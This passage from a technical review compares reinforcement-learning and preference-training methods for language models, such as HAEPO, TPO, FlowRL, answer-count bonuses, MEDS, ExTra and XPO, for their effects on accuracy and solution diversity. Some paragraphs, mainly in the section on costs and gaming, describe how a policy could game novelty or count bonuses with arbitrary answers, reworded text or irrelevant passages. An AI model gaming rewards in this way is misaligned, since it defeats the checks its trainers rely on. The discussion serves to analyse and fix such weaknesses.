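A biased gradient can still work well. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a German–English model to a new kind of text using only BLEU scores as rewards. Minimum risk training raised the model's score from 20.35 to 27.08, while the best policy-gradient variant reached 24.86. However, minimum risk training had the advantage of using five samples per sentence instead of one.

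The translations improved, but the distributions became more peaked, with the average probability of the most likely next token rising by 104 per cent with minimum risk training and by 89 per cent with the basic policy gradient. This is a good reason to consider HAEPO's effects on quality and variety separately, since the method could well raise rewards and still narrow the policy.

### Bandits, random walks and other small problems

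Two of HAEPO's four main experiments used very simple problems. In a bandit problem, the policy repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each trajectory is one choice long, so there is no sequence to aggregate, and trajectory length can't make the log-likelihoods spread apart. Good results on bandits are therefore little evidence of whether aggregating a long history helps.

The random-walk experiment compared HAEPO with PPO and DPO on state spaces of size 10 and 20, with sparse rewards. Trivedi and colleagues report that HAEPO became more robust on the larger problem and kept exploring early in training. HAEPO took about 15 per cent less time per 100 updates than PPO and 32 per cent less than DPO, but these figures don't show how many updates each method needs.

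The appendix adds two small tests of how to rescale returns. In the first, an agent has five steps to advance along a chain and earns a reward of 1 only if it advances every time. When HAEPO subtracted the mean return and divided by the standard deviation, the average return reached about 0.8 by the 100th update. When it instead divided returns by their sum, the average levelled off at about 0.5 and varied widely between runs.

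Trivedi and colleagues attribute the difference to centring and lower variance. But centring can't affect HAEPO's gradient, so the scale of the rewards must be responsible. If four of eight trajectories succeed, the reward gap between success and failure is 2 after dividing by the standard deviation and 0.25 after dividing by the sum, so the first method takes larger steps at the same learning rate.

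In the second test, a shop decides how many items to order, from 0 to 10, before it knows the demand. Dividing by the sum raised the average profit to about 10 within 50 updates, while the standardised version peaked at about 7. With the stated prices and demand, ordering at random earns 7.3 on average, so the standardised version did no better than chance. The best choice, always ordering five items, earns 13.0 on average, about 3 more than the version that divides by the sum.

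### CartPole

In CartPole, a standard control problem, a policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Trivedi and colleagues trained a small network on batches of eight episodes, with five random seeds and up to 200 seconds per run. PPO reached the maximum return in about 40 seconds. HAEPO took about 130 seconds with its entropy and KL coefficients both at 0.1, and about 140 without those terms.

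HAEPO's learning curve was smoother than PPO's, and its return stayed close to the maximum once it got there. Without the two extra terms, the curve oscillated heavily, so they seem to help with stability, at least on this problem. Trivedi and colleagues describe HAEPO's sample efficiency as competitive, but the graph plots return against time in seconds, and the number of episodes a method completes per second depends on the implementation.

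The weights may explain much of the delay. CartPole gives one point for each step the pole stays up, so the best episodes are also the longest. An untrained policy chooses left or right with about equal probability, so each step roughly halves an episode's probability. An episode of 30 steps then gets roughly a thousandth of the weight of one with 20 steps, despite its higher return, so HAEPO at first learns least from its best episodes. Trivedi and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the curves alone can't confirm it.

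### Reddit summaries

The only language-model experiment used two small models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion. Both learned to summarise Reddit posts, first from 1,000 supervised examples and then through 1,000 updates with HAEPO, GRPO or DPO, in batches of four. For HAEPO and GRPO, the reward combined word overlap, similarity in meaning and closeness in length. DPO trained the models to prefer a reference summary to a model-written one.

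Forty people then rated summaries from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

| Model | HAEPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 3.9 ± 0.8 | 3.5 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 1.2 | 3.7 ± 1.2 |

HAEPO had the highest average rating for both models, but its lead over GRPO (0.5 and 0.3 points) is smaller than the spread of GRPO's ratings. Trivedi and colleagues add that HAEPO's ratings varied less. This is true for Qwen, but for Llama, DPO's ratings varied least.

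The sample was also small. Each questionnaire contained two posts, with one summary of each post from every combination of method and model. There were five questionnaires with eight raters each, so every average in the table covers at most ten summaries. Trivedi and colleagues recruited the raters through social media and personal connections, and had hoped for 60. The number of training runs is also unclear, because the paper reports three random seeds in the setup and five in the results.

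On Qwen, training took 20 minutes with HAEPO, 25 with GRPO and 28 with DPO. Peak memory was 28 gigabytes for HAEPO, 38 for GRPO and 26 for DPO. HAEPO's shorter training time and lower memory use are practical advantages over GRPO, though they were measured in a single small setup.

Raters commented that DPO's summaries were detailed but too long, and that HAEPO's were concise. Some disliked occasional swearing in GRPO's. HAEPO's weights favour short responses, which could have contributed to this concision, but the reward for HAEPO and GRPO also included length, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

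None of this measures diversity, which would require several summaries of the same post from each trained model. A model that could write only one summary of each post would have done just as well if that summary was good.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the best coefficients vary considerably between tasks and that they tested trajectories of up to about 1,000 steps. They also say they left out the common chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, partly because they lacked the computing power for larger models. There seems to be no independent replication of HAEPO and no later version with larger experiments.

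### Other losses over whole responses

Later methods also work with whole responses but define the weights or the target differently. The closest to HAEPO is Target Policy Optimization (TPO). Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, starts from the same softmax over sequence log-likelihoods. TPO then builds a target by multiplying each response's weight by the exponential of its standardised reward $u_k$ and rescaling:

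$$t_k \propto w_k \exp(u_k).$$

Training moves the weights towards this fixed target, and the push on each response is $t_k - w_k$. This push shrinks as the policy approaches the target, so TPO can safely reuse a batch for several updates.

*Listwise Policy Optimization* (LPO; Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the softmax by dividing each response's probability by its probability under the policy that sampled it. For fresh samples the two probabilities are equal, so every response starts with the same weight, and counting probability twice is no longer a problem. LPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens, which removes most of the advantage of short responses.

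For the three responses in the earlier example, the formulas give the following pushes. Only the proportions within a row are comparable, because LPO and GRPO push on the average log-probability per token, while TPO and HAEPO push on the sum over tokens.

| Method | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAEPO | −0.0136 | +0.0135 | +0.0001 |
| TPO | −0.064 | +0.062 | +0.001 |
| LPO (forward KL) | −0.27 | −0.17 | +0.43 |
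| GRPO | −0.37 | −0.07 | +0.44 |

TPO still pushes the good response only about 1/56 as hard as the fair one. That is better than HAEPO's 1/150, but the initial weights still limit the push. With LPO, only the good response gains.

TPO nevertheless performs well in Kaddour's tests. In one, a small network had to output ten binary tokens and earned a reward only if all were right. TPO ended with errors in 7.4 per cent of sequences and GRPO in 50.4 per cent. All the sequences had the same length, so the softmax could not favour short ones. On a graph-colouring task with Qwen3-1.7B, TPO reached a score of about 0.96 while GRPO stayed near zero. On school mathematics, both finished at about 85 to 87 per cent.

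These tests also complicate the argument against likelihood weights. When Kaddour removed the old policy's weights from TPO's target, the error rate on the ten-token task rose above 99 per cent, probably because most groups contain only failures at first. Such a group has no effect on the first update if the target includes the old weights. Without them, the target gives all the failures equal weight, so training pushes the model to make wrong answers equally likely. The old weights can therefore be useful in a target, even though they slow learning from rare successes. Kaddour reports accuracy and reward, so the results don't show how TPO affects variety.

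Qu and colleagues did report two measures related to variety, pass@k and token entropy. They compared LPO with GRPO and two variants on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry, for 15 comparisons in all. The version of LPO with a forward KL divergence had the higher pass@k in all 15, and the version with reverse KL in 11. Each had the higher pass@1 in 13. Both generally kept token entropy higher than the baselines did. The pass@k results are encouraging, but higher accuracy also raises pass@k, and token entropy is only a rough measure of how many different solutions remain.

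The comparison suggests that HAEPO's main problem was its use of each response's raw probability, rather than the softmax. Qu and colleagues also use a softmax, but they measure each response's probability against its probability when sampled. They prove that, for fresh samples, a reverse-KL version of their method makes the same first update as a group-based policy gradient.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, leave out the softmax across responses. They train the policy so that the log-likelihood of each response matches a value set by its reward. A small extra network estimates the normalising term, $\log Z(x)$. Before adjustments, the loss for one response is

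$$\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - b\,\hat{r} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the standardised reward and $b$ is 15 in their experiments. The loss is zero when the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(15\,\hat{r})$. This is the familiar optimum of reward with a KL penalty, with a penalty weight of 1/15. Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as matching a distribution of rewards instead of maximising reward, but the target is as sharp as those that DPO typically uses.

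FlowRL reports a problem with long responses that applies directly to HAEPO. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the summed log-probabilities made gradients explode, so FlowRL divides both log-likelihoods by the length of the response. This also makes the target much sharper. If all responses have $T$ tokens, the adjusted loss is zero when the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(15\,T\,\hat{r})$, so for 1,000-token responses the exponent is a thousand times as large as it would be without the division. Any variety that FlowRL preserves among answers with different rewards must therefore come from incomplete training, not from its exact target.

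FlowRL's results are mixed but better documented than HAEPO's. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.4 per cent with FlowRL, 43.3 with PPO and 38.3 with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6 with FlowRL, 32.0 with PPO and 32.5 with GRPO, although GRPO beat FlowRL by ten points on one benchmark. When GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solutions to competition problems, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the best of the other methods. But in Sinha and colleagues' puzzles, FlowRL found fewer of the valid answers than GRPO on two of three tasks.

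## Methods that remember earlier answers during training

Unlike HAEPO, some methods keep a record of earlier answers. Most of them use it to change the reward, either by adding an exploration bonus for new answers or by subtracting a penalty for repeated mistakes. These changes usually raised accuracy and often pass@k. The experiments rarely separate the effect of past answers from that of the current batch, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the memory. In the most direct comparison so far, a penalty with no memory preserved more variety than a bonus based on counts of past answers.

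### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues keep a simple record. For each mathematics problem $x$, they count how many times the run has given each final answer $a$. If the count is $N(x,a)$, the exploration bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right).$$

They multiply this by 0.1 for Llama or 0.2 for Qwen and add the result to the GRPO advantage. Counting is practical because the models give few different answers. Even with many samples, the base models averaged fewer than 50 different answers per problem.

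A bonus of at most 0.2 is small compared with the advantage of 1.73 that a correct response received in the earlier GRPO example. But when all eight responses in a group are wrong, their GRPO advantages are all zero, so the bonus alone determines which responses become more likely.

A model could get this bonus by writing an arbitrary number after its usual reasoning. To prevent this, Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the policy update, so the bonus reinforces only the reasoning before the answer.

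The formula comes from upper confidence bound (UCB) methods for bandit problems, where rewards are noisy. After $N$ tries, the uncertainty about an option's value is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the bonus compensates for this uncertainty. A mathematics checker has no such noise, so one try is enough to show that an answer is wrong, but the plain bonus still rewards that answer on its tenth or hundredth appearance.

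The plain bonus helped models solve more of their training problems in every setting, but it clearly improved test results only for Llama trained on the easier problems. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to known wrong answers hurts generalisation, so they tried subtracting a baseline from the bonus, which allows the exploration term to be negative. The baseline is either the average bonus of the other responses in the group or a constant, set to 0.5 for the harder problems and 1 for the easier ones.

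| Times the answer has appeared | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Minus 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| Minus 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.9 |

With a constant of 0.5, the term is positive until an answer's fourth appearance and negative afterwards. With a constant of 1, it is never positive, so on the easier problems the bonus only penalizes repetition.

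Part of the constant version's higher accuracy could come from an effect that has little to do with remembering answers. Song and colleagues note that subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason that a baseline does. But they set the exploration term to zero for groups in which every answer is correct, because GRPO gives these groups no signal and a negative term would only make correct responses less likely. They still subtract the constant in all other groups, so on average the update gains an extra push towards groups that are entirely correct.

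Their last method uses no memory at all. It penalises each response according to how many others in its group of $n$ reach the same answer:

$$b_{\text{batch}}(a_i) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\{a_j = a_i\}.$$

If a group of eight contains one answer five times, another twice and a third once, the penalties are 0.5, 0.125 and 0. A bonus of 1 for answers that appear only once in the group brought no meaningful improvement.

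### Memory against a batch penalty

The table gives test results at the end of training, averaged over three runs and four sets of competition and school mathematics problems. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@32, in per cent. DAPO is a harder training set than MATH.

| Method | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
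| Plain count bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Count bonus, group baseline | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| Count bonus, constant baseline | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch penalty | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The constant version beat GRPO on pass@1 in all four settings and on pass@32 in three. The batch penalty had a higher pass@32 than the constant version in all four, by 0.5 to 3.2 points, though the smallest gaps are within the variation between runs. The constant version had a higher pass@1 than the batch penalty in three settings. Memory seems to help more with accuracy on a single attempt, and the batch penalty more with repeated attempts.

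Pass@32 fell during training for all the methods. On the harder problems, Llama with GRPO reached 47.4 per cent at its best checkpoint and fell to 36.2 by the end. The constant version fell from 44.8 to 39.3, and the batch penalty from 46.9 to 41.0. Stopping GRPO early would therefore have given a higher pass@32 than either of the other two methods had at the end of the full run, although GRPO's best pass@1 was only 21.8 per cent.

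Song and colleagues also counted how many different answers each method gave in a batch of eight. On problems the run had not yet solved, GRPO gave 4.81, the constant version 4.86 and the batch penalty 5.39. The standard deviations over two runs were about 0.1, so memory did not detectably change the variety within a batch. On solved problems, all three methods gave about 2.3 different answers.

This doesn't measure useful variety, because the answers to an unsolved problem are essentially all wrong. Correct solutions to a problem all add to the same count, so a geometric proof that appears for the first time gets no more credit than the hundredth copy of an algebraic one. Counting final answers can therefore help a model find a correct solution, but it can't directly help the model keep several different ones.

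The memory increased historical exploration, which is the breadth of the search over the whole training run. The constant version solved more training problems and tried more distinct answers than the batch penalty did. The benefit was even larger on 996 problems that the base Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. Both exploration methods solved more of these problems than GRPO did, but training on them didn't meaningfully improve any method's test results.

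### What the bandit theorems assume

Song and colleagues support their approach with a bandit model. Each of $K$ options stands for a reasoning trace that leads to one of $m$ final answers, and the reward depends only on the answer. Regret is the expected reward a learner loses over $T$ rounds by not always choosing the best answer. Since there are far fewer answers than traces, one might hope that regret depends on $m$ and not on $K$.

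Without further assumptions, it doesn't. For any algorithm, they prove that there is a problem on which regret is at least proportional to

$$\Delta \, \min\left(T, \frac{K}{s_*}\right),$$

where $s_*$ is the number of traces that lead to the best answer and $\Delta$ is that answer's advantage in reward. If only one trace in a million leads to the best answer, finding it can take on the order of a million tries, even when there are only two possible answers.

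The positive theorem bounds regret at order $\sqrt{mT \log T}$, but it needs a strong assumption about generalisation. Once the learner has seen one trace that leads to an answer, it must know every other trace that leads there, so that it can choose or avoid them all. Song and colleagues call this idealised and also analyse a weaker version, in which the learner can rule out only some of those traces. This adds $(1-\bar\rho)/p_*$ to the bound, where $\bar\rho$ is the share of all traces that the learner can rule out and $p_*$ is the share that lead to the best answer. If $p_*$ is one in a million, the added term is 100,000 when the learner can rule out 90 per cent of traces, compared with a million when it can rule out none.

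The theorems therefore justify counting answers only to the extent that updating on one trace changes the probability of other traces with the same answer. Language models surely generalise this way to some degree, but Song and colleagues don't measure how much. Low regret also doesn't guarantee variety, since a learner can achieve it by repeating one solution.

### Remembering mistakes

Two responses can reach the same wrong number through different errors, or different numbers through the same error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, try to record the error itself. Their method, MEDS, keeps a separate memory of wrong responses for each problem and penalises errors that keep coming back:

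1. Take the first token of the response's final answer and read off the model's score for it at each of the last 14 layers. The way the score develops from layer to layer serves as a rough fingerprint of the reasoning.
2. Add these 14 numbers to the problem's memory.
3. Group similar fingerprints with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves outliers ungrouped.
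4. Subtract a penalty from the reward that depends on the size of the response's cluster $C$:

$$\min\big(\alpha \log(|C| + 1),\, \beta\big).$$

For two of the three models, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. An error in a cluster of two receives a penalty of 0.11, and the penalty reaches its maximum at a cluster of seven. The third model's settings are one-fifth as large, but its penalty reaches its maximum at the same cluster size. Since each problem gets 16 responses per visit, a common error can reach the maximum penalty in one visit, after which further occurrences don't increase it.

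Liu and colleagues compare MEDS with DAPO, on which it builds. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | DAPO pass@1 | MEDS pass@1 | DAPO pass@128 | MEDS pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 52.5 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6 | 56.5 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 84.6 |

The largest gain in pass@128 was on Qwen3-8B, and most of it came from one benchmark, OlympiadBench, where the score rose from 70.8 to 82.7. The Qwen3 models were limited to 7,168 tokens per answer, which may also have affected the scores, as token limits did in Yang's pass@k tests.

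In one ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Liu and colleagues put all of a problem's errors into a single cluster. Average pass@128 was 82.6, about the same as DAPO's. This is weaker evidence that the clustering matters than they suggest, because when every wrong answer in a group has the same penalty, the rewards still take only two values and normalising them gives the same advantages as before. The ablation is in effect a second DAPO run, which makes it useful for estimating noise. Average pass@128 differed from the first run by only 0.25 points, although the score on one benchmark differed by 4. MEDS's lead of 1.15 points on this model may therefore be real, but two of the three other ways of building the fingerprints scored below DAPO on pass@128.

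The fingerprints are also less accurate than they seem. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted 800 wrong responses into 11 types of error, and Liu and colleagues checked how often the clustering agreed with Claude about whether two responses belonged together. The two agreed on 61.2 per cent of pairs. Putting every response in one cluster gave 45.2 per cent agreement, so Claude must have judged about 45 per cent of the pairs to be the same type. Treating every pair as different would therefore have given about 55 per cent agreement, only six points less than MEDS.

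A theorem in the paper states that penalising repeated errors can't lower the expected reward. Its proof assumes that a response with a higher repetition count never has a higher reward than one with a lower count. Taken literally, this assumption fails whenever a correct answer and a new wrong answer both have a count of zero. The proof needs only a weaker condition, that the average reward doesn't rise with the count. This condition always holds when rewards are right-or-wrong and only errors are penalised. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 20 per cent of the time, a known error 60 per cent and a new error 20 per cent. If the penalty halves the weight of the known error, the shares become 29, 43 and 29 per cent, so both the correct answer and the new error become more likely.

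With partial credit, even the weaker condition can fail. If the most frequent response is nearly right and gets a reward of 0.8, while a rarer one gets 0, penalising the frequent response lowers the average reward. The theorem also describes the optimum of an objective with a KL penalty, but DAPO, and therefore MEDS, trains without one. Finally, the theorem concerns expected reward, so a policy could satisfy it while losing all but one correct solution.

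Liu and colleagues measured diversity directly by having Claude Haiku rate the responses. It rated MEDS's responses as more diverse than DAPO's, both within a training step and compared with responses from about an epoch earlier, although diversity fell over time under both methods. The ratings included incorrect responses. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the full memory with clusters built only from the current batch, so the gains could come from penalising common errors, whether or not the method remembers them from earlier epochs.

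### Remembering correct solutions

A method could store correct solutions instead and reward new ones, which comes closer to the goal of useful variety. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, do this with an embedding model. For each problem, they store the embeddings of the six most recent correct responses. A new correct response $y$ with embedding $z$ then earns

$$r_{\text{new}}(y) = 1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi(x)} \cos(z, z'),$$

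where $\Phi(x)$ contains the stored embeddings and those of the other correct responses in the same group. Wrong responses earn nothing, however unusual they are. The bonus joins the advantage after GRPO has normalised the rewards, so a correct response can never rank below a wrong one because of novelty.

Suppose all six responses in a group are correct, so GRPO alone gives no training signal. Five use similar algebra, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to its nearest neighbour. The sixth uses a diagram, and its similarity is 0.6. Each algebraic response gets a reward of 0.05 and the diagram response gets 0.4, so the update favours the less common method.

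ExTra has a second memory for problems on which every response failed. It cuts the failed responses into partial solutions, picks one that the model wrote with low token entropy, and later has the model continue from there. In a test on 600 partial solutions, those with lower entropy led to correct answers somewhat more often (a rank correlation of −0.23 within problems).

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with each part separately and with both. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

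| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Restarting from partial solutions only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Both | 52.0 | 73.2 |

The novelty bonus accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The memory of partial solutions slightly lowered pass@16 when used alone. A record of earlier answers can therefore narrow the search if the method uses it to return to old attempts. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method raised pass@16 from 77.2 to 79.8 per cent and pass@1 by one point.

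With the restarts kept, replacing the embedding bonus with a bonus for new four-word sequences lowered pass@16 by five points, to 68.2 per cent. This suggests that rewarding new wording works less well than rewarding new content. Across all responses, right or wrong, ExTra's answers also varied somewhat more than GRPO's in wording and meaning.

None of these ablations removes the six stored responses while keeping the comparison within the group, so they can't show what the memory adds. A simple case suggests that the memory and the within-group comparison have different effects. Hu and colleagues prove that their bonus counts newly found methods if the cosine between two responses is 1 when they use the same method and 0 otherwise. Under the same assumption, suppose a policy solves a problem by the same six methods in every group of six responses. Without the memory, each response would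 get a bonus of 1 in every epoch. With the memory, the bonus would fall to 0 after the first epoch because all six methods would already be stored.

A policy that always repeats one method also earns nothing. After the first epoch, the memory therefore removes the difference in bonus between a varied policy and a collapsed one. A method can earn the bonus again only after it drops out of the six stored responses. The memory can thus help a model find methods and recover lost ones, but only the comparison within the group rewards the model for keeping them. Real embeddings are less clear-cut, but a test without the memory would be easy to run and would show how much this matters.

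### Novelty without a memory

One can also reward unusual solutions without storing any. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) measure how unlikely each correct response is under a frozen reference model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on worked solutions to logic puzzles, froze a copy, and then trained the model on more puzzles with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works with whole responses. They tested the model on mathematics, which neither training stage included.

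For each correct response, they average the negative log-probabilities of the 100 tokens that are least probable under the frozen model. Averaging over all tokens would hide the differences between approaches, because most of the roughly 25,000 tokens in a response are predictable whatever the approach. They then standardise this score among the correct responses to the same puzzle, limit it to between −2 and 2, and add a tenth of it to the reward.

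On the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 was 23 per cent before reinforcement learning, 29 after ordinary GSPO and 36 with the bonus. Pass@1 hardly changed (2.7, 2.8 and 3.2 per cent). The 7-point gain in pass@32 over ordinary GSPO could be due to chance. The model solved 16 problems only with the bonus and 9 only without it. If the bonus had no effect and each of these 25 problems were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23 per cent of the time. On an easier set from the same benchmark, pass@32 fell from 73 to 71 per cent.

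At the checkpoint used for the mathematics tests, accuracy with the bonus was lower on two of the four types of training puzzle and higher on the other two. On the two where it was lower, accuracy was 46.0 per cent, compared with 79.5 without the bonus, and 47.0 per cent, compared with 57.0.

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain on mathematics to changes in how the model reasons. They trained a classifier to label passages by type, such as computing, checking, forming a hypothesis or backtracking. Ordinary GSPO cut hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per response and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, they were 1.2 and 0.41. This is evidence that training can preserve ways of reasoning that it would otherwise reduce. But on the 16 problems solved only with the bonus, only 3 of the 24 successful responses combined hypotheses and backtracking in the pattern the researchers looked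 for, so these changes probably explain only part of the gain.

An advantage of a frozen reference is that the standard of novelty stays fixed as the model learns, but the bonus rewards distance from the old model, which isn't the same as diversity. Suppose seven of eight correct responses now use a method that is unlikely under the frozen model and score 3, while one still uses the old method and scores 2. The bonus adds 0.04 to each of the seven and subtracts 0.2 from the other, even though the old method is now rare. A count of recent solutions would have favoured the old method.

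The training run made only one pass through its puzzles, so a record of earlier answers to each puzzle would have been empty. Any benefit from the novelty bonus therefore came without such a record. In smaller pilot runs, an ordinary entropy bonus reached the same best pass@32 as the novelty bonus, 28 per cent, but its results got worse after five steps, while training with the novelty bonus stayed stable.

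### A record of research ideas

Nearly all these tests use mathematics problems or puzzles with short answers. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more open task, in which a model proposes ways to improve the training of another language model. A separate model turns each proposal into code, and the reward depends on how well the code performs.

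Training Qwen3-30B on this task with GRPO raised the average reward, but the best reward in each epoch showed no clear upward trend. The ideas also became much less varied. In one of the two tasks, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the first 128 proposals and 119 of 128 after 68 epochs. These changes rarely failed because they were easy to implement, whereas more complicated ideas often produced code that didn't run and received no reward.

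Si and colleagues tried to prevent this loss of diversity by putting proposals and results from earlier epochs into the prompt and, separately, by adding a similarity penalty to the reward. They saw no clear gains in the first epochs and stopped the runs early. This is only weak evidence against such methods, because a benefit might have appeared later.

In the same study, a record of past ideas worked well when the researchers did not update the model's weights. In their evolutionary search, they gave a model some earlier proposals that had beaten the baseline and asked it to combine their strengths. They also gave it a random selection of earlier proposals and asked for something completely different. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on one task from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent. On the other task, three rounds of the search with GPT-5 clearly beat sampling the same number of independent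 proposals.

The comparison with reinforcement learning isn't direct, since the search used stronger models (Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5). But the search has a clear advantage for variety because the record keeps a good idea even if the model stops proposing it, and the next prompt can bring it back. During GRPO training, an idea that the policy no longer samples can't receive any reward.

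### Costs, gaming and the need for a checker

A record of earlier answers to a problem is useful only if the problem comes up again. Song and colleagues trained for 700 steps with 256 problems per step, so each of the 7,500 easier problems came up about 24 times and each of the 3,840 harder ones about 47 times. But Chen, Zheng and colleagues found in their work on overtraining that repetition can itself reduce variety. The record may therefore partly repair a loss of variety caused by the repetition it depends on.

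The methods differ widely in how much computing time they add. Counting final answers should add almost none. Liu and colleagues report that MEDS took 6 to 9 per cent longer than DAPO. ExTra added about 328 seconds to each training step, about 200 of them for computing and comparing embeddings. Hu and colleagues suggest counting word sequences instead where speed matters more. ExTra still generated far fewer responses than DAPO, which needed about three batches per step to replace the groups it discards. The frozen-reference bonus requires each response's probabilities under the reference model, which training with a KL penalty already computes.

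A smaller record could hold only a running average of past token entropy. The average would show whether the policy is becoming more certain, but it couldn't be used to identify a repeated answer or recover a solution method that the policy no longer produces.

A bonus for wrong answers can teach the model new mistakes. The plain count bonus rewards them directly, and a penalty on common errors can have the same effect. Suppose all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, and MEDS penalises 12 of them by 0.2 for a common error and the other 4 by 0.16 for a new one. If training keeps this group and normalises its rewards, the 4 new errors each get an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer gets when a quarter of the group is correct. DAPO normally discards such groups, which would prevent this but would also remove the exploration signal from unsolved problems.

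Restricting the bonus to correct responses avoids this problem, but a model can still game the reward by changing its wording or adding an irrelevant passage to move the response's embedding away from the stored ones. Under the frozen-reference bonus, 100 unusual word choices in a 25,000-token response would be enough to raise the score. In ExTra, a bonus five times the default lowered pass@1 from 52.0 to 41.6 per cent and pass@16 from 73.2 to 60.9 per cent, both below ordinary GRPO. Hu and colleagues conclude that novelty should supplement the reward for correctness and not dominate it.

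Restricting the bonus in this way also requires a checker that can identify correct responses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their methods apply only where a program can verify answers and the number of possible answers is manageable. Like inverse probability scaling, exact counts don't help with essays, because two essays are almost never identical. Some preference training methods instead use estimated counts, which can treat similar responses as partial repeats. For stories or advice, a reward model or a judge would also have to decide which responses are good enough for a bonus, and a policy could then increase its reward by finding unusual responses that the judge overrates.

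## Adding exploration and diversity to preference training

When no checker is available, the best evidence of increased variety comes from Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which keeps no record of earlier responses. It uses the ordinary DPO loss but picks pairs in which a rare good response is preferred to a common poor one. Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO) keeps a record by estimating how often similar responses have appeared. It raised win rates, but its main experiments didn't measure diversity.

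### Online DPO explores only by chance

Online DPO repeats a cycle in which the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a person or a model picks the better one, the new pair joins the dataset, and training continues with the DPO loss. Iterative DPO works the same way but collects a large batch of pairs from each version of the policy. Both can in principle overcome offline DPO's coverage limit, because responses missing from the original data can get labels.

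However, the policy has to produce that response first, and nothing in the cycle encourages it to try unusual ones. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail even when a prompt has only two possible responses. If the reference policy almost never gives the better one, nearly every pair contains the worse response twice. Both copies have the same log-ratio, so the loss is log 2 for every policy and the pair provides no gradient. Training therefore can't improve the policy until the better response is sampled by chance.

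With an unfavourable reference policy, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying well below the optimum for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is fewer than 2 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ but about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The proof therefore matters mostly when the KL penalty is weak, so that the best policy may be far from the reference.

### XPO moves probability away from familiar responses

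The same paper proposes Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which adds one term to the loss. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y$, comes from the reference policy. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

where the sum covers all the reference responses so far, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term, and the DPO loss is also a sum over pairs.

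XPO's extra term lowers the likelihood of responses that the reference policy typically gives. Probabilities must sum to one, so other responses become more likely. Suppose two policies have the same DPO loss, but the first makes both responses in a pair ten times less likely than the second does. The extra term is 2.3α lower for the first policy, whichever response was sampled from the reference policy. XPO therefore favours the first policy, which leaves more probability for other responses.

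XPO thus deliberately causes the probability displacement that is a fault in offline DPO. Offline training has no check on which responses gain probability, but in an online run the policy will sample some of them, and new labels can correct the policy if those responses are bad.

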